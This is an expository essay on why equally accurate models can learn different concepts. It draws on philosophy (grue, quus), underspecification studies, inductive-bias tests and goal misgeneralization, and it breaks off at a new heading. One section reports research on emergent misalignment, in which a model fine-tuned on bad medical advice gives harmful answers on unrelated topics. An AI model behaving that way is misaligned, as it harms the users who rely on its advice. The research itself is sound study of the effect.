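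The 999 rules of the form "contains 'lizard' but not some other word" are harder to rule out. A five-word string with 'lizard' in it contains at most four other words, so each yes answer rules out at most four of these rules, and the evaluator needs 250 well-chosen strings. With random strings, the evaluator would need about 4,900 items for a 95% chance of ruling out all 999.

Goldman and Kearns also describe the worst possible class, which contains the intended concept and every variant that differs from it in the label of exactly one input. Each test item rules out only one variant, so the evaluator has to test all N possible inputs. For five-word strings over a vocabulary of 1,000 words, N is 10^15, and testing them all at a million strings a second would take about 32 years.

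Confirming a variant takes only one item, the input that it flips. If the intended concept were not in the class, every remaining member would have a teaching dimension of 1. The intended concept is hard to confirm because each variant differs from it on a different input.

In general, finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem, where an item covers a rival if the rival and the intended concept label that item differently. We know of no fast way to find the exact minimum, but Goldman and Kearns note that repeatedly choosing the item that covers the most remaining rivals gives a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

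### Grue, gavagai and quus

Three well-known arguments in philosophy start from the fact that a finite record of answers fits many rules. Nelson Goodman's, from 1954, concerns prediction. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, something is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green and was observed before t, so it is also grue. If a generalisation gains support from each instance that fits it, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have gained the same support. Yet they predict different colours for an emerald first seen tomorrow, and no test before midnight can include an item on which the two concepts disagree. Goodman concluded that fitting past instances is not enough to make a prediction reasonable.

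Quine's argument is about what a word refers to. A linguist studying an unknown language notices that speakers agree to "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is. The word might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, the others are too. Pointing doesn't help distinguish them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

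Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" might separate the readings, but the linguist must first have translated "same", and Quine argues that a suitable change in that translation can preserve any of the readings. He accepts that "Gavagai", as a whole sentence, reports a rabbit, but he concludes that assent and dissent leave open what the word refers to. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, states the central premise as the claim that these translations make little difference to which sentences count as true. An image classifier that can only output "rabbit" or "no rabbit" provides even less evidence than Quine's speakers, because nobody can ask it whether two rabbits are the same.

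In 1982, Saul Kripke presented an argument about rules as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises it with the example of a person who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. All the person's past answers fit both plus and "quus", an operation that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A sceptic therefore asks why the right answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

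An evaluator can distinguish plus from quus by asking for 68 + 57. But if the candidate class contains plus and a quus-like operation for every cut-off, no finite test can identify plus, because an operation with a cut-off above the largest number tested will give the same answers. Two sums are enough to identify quus, because only the operation with a cut-off of 57 gives 112 for 56 + 56 and 5 for 57 + 1.

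Kripke's sceptic also has a deeper question, which would remain even if we knew every answer a person would give. PhilPapers' *kripkenstein on meaning* asks what makes it the case that a person's "+" stands for addition. Pointing to an instruction the person once learned doesn't settle this, since a sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too. Another answer is that the person was disposed to reply 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions alone cannot separate the rule from the errors. The objection applies equally to models. A complete list of the labels a model would give includes its mistakes, and the list alone does not show which concept the model follows imperfectly.

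### Entrenchment, natural properties and simplicity

Goodman's reply to the grue problem was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that it is no easier to establish which predicates are entrenched than which classes matter in nature. Everyone who predicted that something would be "green" did so before t, and the record would look the same if the word had meant grue all along. Entrenchment also depends on how people have used words. It gives an evaluator a reason to expect "green" from a person, but a model may have learned its rule from something other than human usage.

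David Lewis looked for the answer in the world instead. He held that any set of possible things corresponds to a property, so grue is as much a property as green (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). But he thought some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argues that natural properties are more eligible for words and thoughts to refer to. He adds that this constraint does not come from people's intentions, since a sceptic could reinterpret those too.

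Naturalness comes in degrees, and it has to be weighed against how well an interpretation fits what people say and do. Lewis allows that "grue" can refer to grue, but holds that an interpretation that gives a word this meaning is to that extent worse than one that gives it an ordinary colour. Even if Lewis is right about human reference, his view gives evaluators only limited help, because many intended concepts are not very natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of less natural properties include being a cappuccino, and being spam is presumably another. A rival concept that tracks a simple physical or statistical feature of the inputs may be more natural than the one the designers wanted.

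One reply is to favour simplicity by choosing the shortest rule that fits the data, and "green" is shorter than "green before t and blue afterwards". Goodman responded by defining a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. A speaker whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" has to define green as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t", and blue in a similar way, so for that speaker the "grue" rule is shorter.

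Which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. The letter rule is shorter as a regular expression (`lizard` rather than `\blizard\b`), but the word rule is simpler in a language whose basic operation compares whole words. A theorem in algorithmic complexity limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of a rule's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the rule. For rules as short as these, however, that amount can easily exceed the difference in length between them. Simplicity is useful evidence when the evaluator has independent reason to think that the learner tends to learn rules that are short in a particular description language.

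### Claims relative to a candidate class

Each of these replies adds something to the test answers, such as a history of usage, a ranking by naturalness or a choice of language. Some such addition is unavoidable, because a claim that a model learned a concept is always relative to a candidate class, or to a prior that assigns each member of the class a probability before the test.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows how much knowing the learning algorithm can help. Its example uses rules that answer yes to every number from a cut-off θ upwards. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a no for 8 and a yes for 9 identify the cut-off as 9. If the inputs can be any real number, every finite set of answers fits infinitely many cut-offs. However, a support vector machine, which is a learning algorithm, puts its cut-off midway between the closest examples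 with opposite labels. A teacher who knows this can specify the cut-off exactly with two training examples.

Chen and colleagues give a general version for a learner that ranks hypotheses in a fixed order and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher then has to exclude only the rivals that the learner ranks at least as high as the target. If the learner ranks the word rule above all its one-flip variants, the number of examples needed to exclude those variants falls from 10^15 to zero. The conclusion that the learner holds the word rule rather than a variant then depends entirely on the evidence for the ranking.

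Small changes to the class of concepts can also change how many test items are needed to identify one of them. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) lists 13 concepts over five inputs. Confirming the concept that labels every input "no" requires testing all five inputs, but if one rival concept is removed from the list, four are enough.

A critic could object that this makes a claim such as "the model learned the word rule" empty, because the claim seems to reflect the choice of rival concepts more than the model. An evaluator can defend it by choosing a short list of rivals, and an opponent can defeat it by adding a strange one.

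Without restricting the class of concepts or weighting them by a prior, test answers would support no predictions about untested inputs. Suppose the class contains every possible way of labelling N inputs, and the model has labelled n of them. The version space then contains 2^(N − n) concepts. For any untested input, exactly half of these give the label yes and half give no, however many items the model has already labelled correctly. Anyone who expects a tested model to behave sensibly on the next input is therefore relying on a restricted class or a prior, whether or not they state it.

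A relative claim can also be easy to disprove. "Of these five rules, the model follows the word rule" is false if a model that makes no slips labels even one 'lizards' string yes. The claim is more informative if the list is longer and includes rivals that a learner might plausibly adopt. An evaluator can also make predictions before narrowing the list to one rule, if all the remaining rules agree on the input. For example, if only the word rule and the capitals rule remain, both predict a yes for any string with a lower-case 'lizard'.

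The critic is right about claims that don't state the class of candidate concepts, and about claims whose class is so small that the intended concept was almost certain to be selected. If the class has only one member, the evaluator "identifies" the concept without running a test. Stating the class at least lets other people propose a missing candidate and test it. This matters because if the class omits the model's actual rule, the one candidate left after testing may be wrong.

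### Whether the intended concept is itself determinate

In the 'lizard' example, the designers have an exact rule, but designers often start with only a word or a short description. Even "bachelor", the textbook case of a word with a neat definition, is not defined precisely. Quine concedes in a footnote that ages, divorce and bachelors of arts complicate its equivalence to "unmarried man". If the intended concept leaves some cases undecided, an evaluator needs to know which differences between it and the model are errors.

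Designers leave some cases undecided because they never thought of them. For example, the description "contains the word 'lizard'" does not settle how to label "lizard-skin". But it clearly covers "river shoe lizard cloud pear", so the right label is yes even if nobody has considered that input. Kripke's sceptic would dispute even that, but the same doubt applies to every label a person gives, so it is no reason to judge models differently.

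A model's label for "lizard-skin" can be an error only after the designers decide whether the concept applies to it, a decision that makes the concept more precise. They should decide before they look at the model's labels. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the concept to fit the model, and the test could no longer show that the model learned something else.

One reason people who label data may also disagree is that they know different facts. Quine observes that speakers differ in which men prompt them to say "bachelor", even though they all connect the word with "unmarried man". Much of that variation comes from what the speakers know about particular men. If two labellers disagree because only one of them knows that a man has married, that labeller is right, and a model that contradicts the facts has made an error, at least if its input included them.

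If labellers know the same facts but apply different rules, the evaluator has to choose whose rule is the standard before counting errors. A majority vote may not match any labeller's rule. Suppose one labeller accepts 'lizards' and 'LIZARD' as instances of the word, another accepts 'lizards' and 'lizard-skin', and a third accepts 'LIZARD' and 'lizard-skin'. The majority accepts all three forms, which no single labeller does. A model that copied any one labeller perfectly would get one of the three forms wrong by the majority's labels. The evaluator could instead report the model's agreement with each labeller separately, and count as clear errors only the model's labels that every labeller disagrees with.

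Vague concepts have borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Suppose people rate how pushy a marketing email is on a scale from 1 to 10. Everyone agrees that emails rated 1 to 3 are not spam and that emails rated 8 to 10 are, and nobody thinks spam begins at an exact point in between. Any whole number from 4 to 8 is then acceptable as the lowest rating that counts as spam. Marking an email rated 2 as spam is an error because it is wrong under every acceptable cut-off, but marking an email rated 6 as spam is not an error, because it is right under some of them.

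Judging each label separately would still miss some errors. If a filter marks emails rated 5 as spam and emails rated 6 as ordinary, each label is acceptable on its own, but no single cut-off produces both. The filter's labels must all fit the same acceptable version of the concept.

The evaluator then only needs to show that every concept left in the version space is acceptable, and doesn't have to narrow it to one. Goldman and Kearns mention a related relaxation, in which the examples only have to rule out concepts that are not close to the target.

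Relaxing the goal in this way can make an impossible test easy. No finite set of answers identifies an exact cut-off on a continuous scale. But if any cut-off above 3 and up to 8 is acceptable, two answers are enough: "not spam" for an email rated 3 and "spam" for an email rated 8. This works only if every candidate concept is a cut-off on this scale, because a filter that responds to the email's length could give the same two answers.

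## How equally accurate models come to hold different concepts

A spam filter that responds to an email's length is so far only hypothetical. Researchers test whether training produces such models in practice by training many models in the same way, checking that they score equally well on held-out examples, and then comparing them on a different kind of input.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The training runs use the same data and type of model but differ in a choice that nobody expects to matter, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

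One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples uses an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person is infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, infections grow at 0.2 a day if β is 0.7 a day and D is 2 days, but also if β is 0.25 a day and D is 20 days. In the standard model, about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early counts, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the algorithm happened to start its search.

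### Ties and genuine advantages

Underspecified training is easy to confuse with a different problem, in which a misleading feature raises held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, and may have used information that the photographs do not contain. If so, a network that ignores the ink would score lower on held-out photographs than one that uses it. But the marks will be missing when the network is used to help make the diagnosis.

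More training runs would not fix this network, because a network has to use the ink to get the highest held-out score. In the epidemic example, by contrast, the true values of β and D fit the early data as well as any others, so the procedure could return them without losing accuracy, but nothing in those data favors them over the alternatives.

Retraining helps tell the two problems apart. If the training data reward the misleading feature, identically trained models should all fail in much the same way. If the data leave a tie, some models may fail where others succeed. Variation between runs is therefore good evidence of a tie, but uniform failure doesn't rule one out, because the learner could break the tie the same way every time.

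### Retraining with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues applied this check to several kinds of model. They retrained each model many times, confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. They asked whether the copies' stress-test results varied widely, whether the held-out scores failed to predict that variation, and whether the variation was greater than expected by chance.

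In a study of image classifiers, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a much larger image collection, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary photographs and varied just as little. On low-contrast versions, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The correlations between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images were too weak to distinguish from zero, so a developer who chose the copy with the best held-out accuracy could not have been confident that it was robust.

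They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9% of these images on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary test images from the same categories. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the copies got only about 26% of ObjectNet right and two copies can disagree when both are wrong. The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet are better evidence of real differences, since they varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain (p = 0.002). Their accuracies on the ordinary test did not (p = 0.203), which fits Jordan's finding that networks trained with different seeds hardly differ in quality on the test distribution.

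Another of their studies used BERT, a language model that developers train first on general text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which one of the two people has a named profession and the wording settles the answer, so the pronoun's gender should make no difference. For each profession, the researchers measured how much the gender changed each model's answer and compared this with the real share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

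A correlation of this kind shows how closely a model's answers follow the employment statistics, but not how large the effect on each answer is. Users would still care how closely the answers follow those statistics, and the test score does not reveal it. Across the 100 models, accuracy on the pronoun task had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the gender measure.

### One hundred copies of BERT

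A clear early demonstration concerned grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong.

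The researchers then used HANS, a test set that separates the intended concept from three simpler rules. One is the word-overlap rule, which says that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule usually works on ordinary examples. In the pairs below, the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that applied the rule would get every pair wrong, while a model that guessed would get half right.

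| Type | Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
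| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. At least one copy therefore followed the word-overlap rule on every one, while another gave the intended label about two-thirds of the time. Their scores on the standard test differed by at most 1.2 points.

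No copy learned the intended concept in the wide sense, since even the best scores are far from 100%. A copy that gets 66% of the swaps right follows neither rule consistently. The passives differ from the rest in that all 100 copies failed on them almost completely, so the random choices made no difference there. The shared pretrained weights or the training examples may explain this failure. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

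The same pattern appears in newer, larger models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes language models adapted to transcribe speech. Across six seeds, the share of words they got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a model about four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. But the larger model was trained with only three seeds, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range, so these results don't show that size reduces the problem.

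Some evidence suggests that larger models end up more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models with different seeds assign to each next word. After an earlier phase of divergence, the larger models' predictions grew closer together again late in training, but the smaller models' predictions did not. Predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" also converged faster and more reliably than those for rarer words. Models can therefore agree closely on average over ordinary text while still differing on unusual inputs, where near-equivalent concepts tend to give different predictions.

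### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one concept over others that fit the training examples equally well. It may come from the network's design, the training algorithm or earlier training on other data. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on sentences that fitted two grammatical rules. For some types, all the copies adopted the same rule, but for others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some strongly preferred the other.

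Researchers now widely use that experiment's design. They train a model only on examples that fit both concepts, then test it only on examples that separate them. If the model consistently prefers one concept on the test, the preference must come from the learner's bias, because the training data fit both.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of such tests called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS. It pairs each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the", giving 20 tasks. In the task that pairs "-ing" with "the", every training sentence labelled yes has both features and every one labelled no has neither. Every test sentence has exactly one, so the label the model gives it shows which feature the model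 used. The test sentences are built from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising a sentence pattern.

A model might use "the" only because it cannot identify main verbs. To rule this out, the researchers added nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which the labels depend on that feature alone. They excluded results for any model that did poorly on the relevant control. Most models passed, even those with little pretraining, so a model that preferred surface features could usually detect the linguistic ones too.

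The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic rule's labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. In further runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule, to see how much evidence it took to change which rule the model followed.

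| Words of pretraining | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | did not fully overtake it even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | mixed results even at 0% |

The share of separating examples is how often the two rules disagree on the training data. At 0.1%, a model that follows the surface rule gets only 10 of its 10,000 training sentences wrong. On one task, which pairs irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, those 10 sentences were enough for the version with the most pretraining to adopt the linguistic rule. The versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words adopted it reliably only when the share was 1%.

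The models' preferences also depended on which features were compared. Most models preferred the linguistic rule to sentence length, even when no examples separated the two, but strongly preferred capitalisation to the linguistic rule. If a similar model has learned a surface rule, capitalisation is therefore a better guess than length.

Whether a linguistic bias favours the intended concept depends on the task, though Warstadt and colleagues regard it as the more helpful kind of bias for most language tasks. When the presence of "the" matched the labels perfectly, the version with the most pretraining usually used the linguistic feature instead. If the designers had wanted a detector for the word "the", that model would have learned a rival concept. The same could happen if the intended concept were "contains 'lizard'", which is also a surface rule.

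### More text or a different learner

In the MSGS results, models with more pretraining had a stronger linguistic bias. The 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child hears, gave a reason to doubt that the amount of text matters most. The organisers announced MSGS as a test only two weeks before results were due, to keep entrants from tuning their models to it.

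*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an average MSGS score of 0.24 for the fully trained RoBERTa and 0.26 for Llama 2, a much larger model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). ELC-BERT, a challenge entry with a modified network design, scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words. Another entry, Contextualizer, scored 0.58 with the same amount of text by recombining passages in new contexts. A simple baseline scored 0.13.

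ELC-BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on two more conventional benchmarks (0.85 and 0.87 on a test of grammar, 0.78 and 0.79 on a set of language-understanding tasks), but their inductive biases differed considerably. The winning entries went through their small datasets many times (over 450 times for ELC-BERT), so the comparison concerns the amount of distinct text, not the amount of training. Averaging over MSGS tasks also loses information, because a score near 0.25 could come from a weak preference on every task or from strong preferences in opposite directions.

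Even a model that learns the intended kind of rule may learn a narrower version of it. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", a hierarchical rule matches the verb to its subject, "dogs", and a linear rule matches it to the nearest noun, "donkey". The two rules give the same verb form whenever the subject is also the nearest noun.

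The researchers trained small language models on English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English text from which they had removed the sentences that separate the rules. For half the models, the first language's text included sentences that favour the hierarchical rule. For the other half it did not. Any difference between the two halves must therefore come from the evidence in the first language. On a set of artificial English sentences where the two rules disagree, that evidence raised accuracy by these amounts:

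| First language | Accuracy without the evidence | Accuracy with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best models were far from following the hierarchical rule consistently. On a smaller set of naturally occurring sentences, only English showed a clear gain, and the German result was in the opposite direction.

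In a further experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every word a new identifying number in the second stage of training, so the model couldn't recognise words from the first. With English in both stages, the gain on the artificial sentences fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, even though the grammar hadn't changed. If the models had learned "match the verb to its subject" as a general rule, they should have been able to apply it once they had learned how the new numbers were used. The preference was apparently tied to familiar words, although the researchers had also frozen most of each network during the second stage, which limited how much it could adapt. When they let 1,000 vocabulary items keep their old numbers, the gain returned in full.

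### Narrow and general harmful advice

The same ambiguity affects how a model learns to behave as well as how it classifies inputs. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on harmful answers about one subject starts to give harmful answers about many others. If all the training examples concern medicine, they fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) reports that experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict the effect.

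The team obtained the general solution by fine-tuning alone. In their early experiments, the model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general questions.

The narrow solution was much harder to get. Adding examples of good advice on other subjects, which separate the two concepts, did not produce it. Harmful answers still spread to other subjects when only a sixth of the training data was bad medical advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

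The successful method penalized changes to the model's answers outside medicine, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow concept, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

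To see why, the researchers compared the two solutions in two ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution's changes to the model up and down, and measured the loss on the training examples at each size. (The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the training answers a low probability.) The general solution reached a lower loss, and it did so with smaller changes.
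- **Stability.** They mixed random noise into the changes. If x is the original change and y is noise at right angles to it, the new change is √(1 − η²)x + ηy, where η sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

The researchers also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, and the model returned to the general solution. This is the most direct evidence of the three, because the loss comparison is slightly unfair to the narrow solution, which they had trained to meet an extra requirement.

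The lower loss means that the two solutions did not fit the training data equally well, even though both concepts describe the examples equally well. A plausible explanation is that some concepts are harder for a network to implement than others. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to detect whether a question is medical, and an occasional mistake raises the loss if the model then gives a low probability to the answer in the training data. A model that gives bad advice on every question avoids that risk. The experiments on efficiency and stability do not test this explanation directly.

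Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute how broadly the general solution applies in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from requests for advice to programming tasks, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 52.5% on average.

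*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, this rapid effect disappeared and they could switch the model back and forth.

These results don't rule out a bias towards broad solutions, but they are a reason to include concepts of intermediate breadth among the candidates, rather than only a narrow one and a broad one. For example, a model may have learned something closer to "give harmful answers to questions that resemble the training questions". Testing it only on medical questions and very different ones would not reveal this.

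### How much separating evidence training needs

A few separating examples changed what RoBERTa learned, but good advice on other subjects did not produce a useful narrow solution. The number of separating examples a learner needs also depends on how it uses them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

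In the video game CoinRun, the player runs to the right to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" reward the same moves, and a model may learn to run to the end even when the coin is elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that this problem disappeared when 2% of the training levels had the coin away from the end. They did not try smaller shares.

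Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the share of separating levels α. Standard training optimizes the average reward over all levels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average is within some tolerance t of the best possible. A model that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average falls short of the best possible by at most α. If α is no larger than t, training may stop with that model, though this argument doesn't show that it will. For the same reason, a rival concept's score differs from the intended concept's score by at most the disagreement rate.

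Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the model's highest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward on the level and the reward the model gets. A second algorithm, called the adversary, picks the levels where the model's regret is highest, and the model trains on those. A model that ignores the coin has high regret on exactly the levels where the coin is not at the end, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels, even if they were originally rare.

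If the model can see the whole level, some way of playing has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The ideal version therefore guarantees, for any value of α, that a model within t of that minimum has a regret of at most t on any mix of levels, including one made up entirely of separating levels.

Real adversaries are less reliable. The researchers tested them in three maze games, with α between 0.001% and 10%. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so the rival goal is "go to the corner". With standard training, the mouse reliably went to the cheese only when α was about 10%. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower values. In another game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough for standard training.

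The most capable adversary could edit levels as well as choose them, and it calculated the best possible reward exactly. It prevented the problem at every positive α in all three games. But in the third game, which involves collecting keys to open chests, the same adversary did worse than standard training when it instead estimated the best possible reward from past attempts. It tended to underestimate the regret on the separating levels because high rewards were hard to get by chance there.

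An adversary also can't show the model levels it can't find or create. At α = 0, the editing method worked only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one. All these methods assume the reward is correct on the rare levels. If the designers never decided what counts as success there, more training on those levels would not teach the model what they intended.

No single share of separating examples is enough for every learner. The threshold was 2% in CoinRun, 1% or 10% in the mazes, and 0.1% to 1% in many of the MSGS runs. If a developer reports that 1% of the training data separated two concepts, that is some evidence about which one the model learned, but its strength depends on the task and the training method.

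### From a learner's habits to a particular model

Evidence about inductive bias can be used to set the odds before a model is tested. Suppose a developer has trained 100 text classifiers by the same procedure, and discriminating items show that 90 of them match letters and 10 look for the whole word 'lizard'. For the next classifier trained this way, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the letter rule. If the classifier departs from its rule on 10% of items, two answers with the intended label on discriminating items multiply the odds for the word rule by 81, so the word rule is now favoured 9 to 1. If 99 of the 100 earlier classifiers had matched letters, the letter rule would still be slightly more likely after those two answers.

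Results from similar models can change how much testing a claim about a model needs, but the model itself still has to be tested. The 100 copies of BERT averaged 19% on sentences with subject and object swapped, but one copy scored 66%. Someone who knew only the training procedure, the data and the held-out score could not have told the copies apart.

The calculation also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. Seeds, network designs, the amount of pretraining and the format of the examples all changed the outcome in these experiments, so a frequency from small models in 2020 is weak evidence about the exact odds for a current one. Such results are more useful for deciding which rival concepts belong in the candidate class and which to test first. For example, if similar models tend to rely on capital letters, an evaluator should include strings with 'LIZARD'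 early.

The dependence on seeds also means that a test result may not apply to a retrained model. Developers often retrain a model with the same code and data, see the same held-out score and treat the new version as equivalent. McCoy and colleagues warn that conclusions from a single copy of a model might not hold for other copies. If an evaluator has shown that one version uses the word rule, the next version needs its own test, even if only the seed has changed.

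## Test items on which the concepts disagree

Most random test items can't show which of two near-equivalent concepts a model learned. An evaluator who has specific candidate concepts in mind can write items that distinguish them. The evaluator lists the candidates, works out the label each one gives to various possible items, keeps the items on which the labels differ, and runs the model on those. Each candidate's score is the number of the model's answers that match its labels.

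Suppose a text classifier scored 100% on lower-case strings in which 'lizard' always came first if it appeared at all. All five 'lizard' rules fit that result. The evaluator now writes four strings, one for each way in which a rival departs from the word rule:

| New string | Contains the word | Starts with it | Contains the letters | Any capitals | Or 'zyrpluk' | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
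| river shoe lizard cloud pear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| river shoe lizards cloud pear | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| river shoe LIZARD cloud pear | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| river shoe zyrpluk cloud pear | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| **Answers predicted** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | |

Only the letter rule predicts all four answers. If the model deviates from its rule on 10% of items, these answers have a probability of 0.9^4 = 0.656 under the letter rule, 0.9^3 × 0.1 = 0.073 under the word rule, and 0.9^2 × 0.1^2 = 0.008 under each of the others. If the five rules were equally likely before the test, the letter rule now has a probability of 87%, the word rule about 10%, and the other three about 1% each.

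Only one string favors the letter rule over the word rule, so the next item should be another string with 'lizards'. A second yes would raise the probability of the letter rule to 98%. The evaluator should change the surrounding words, because if the first yes was a slip, the same words might cause it again. More strings with 'LIZARD' wouldn't help distinguish the two leading rules, since both label them no.

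### Crossed features, minimal pairs and conflicting cues

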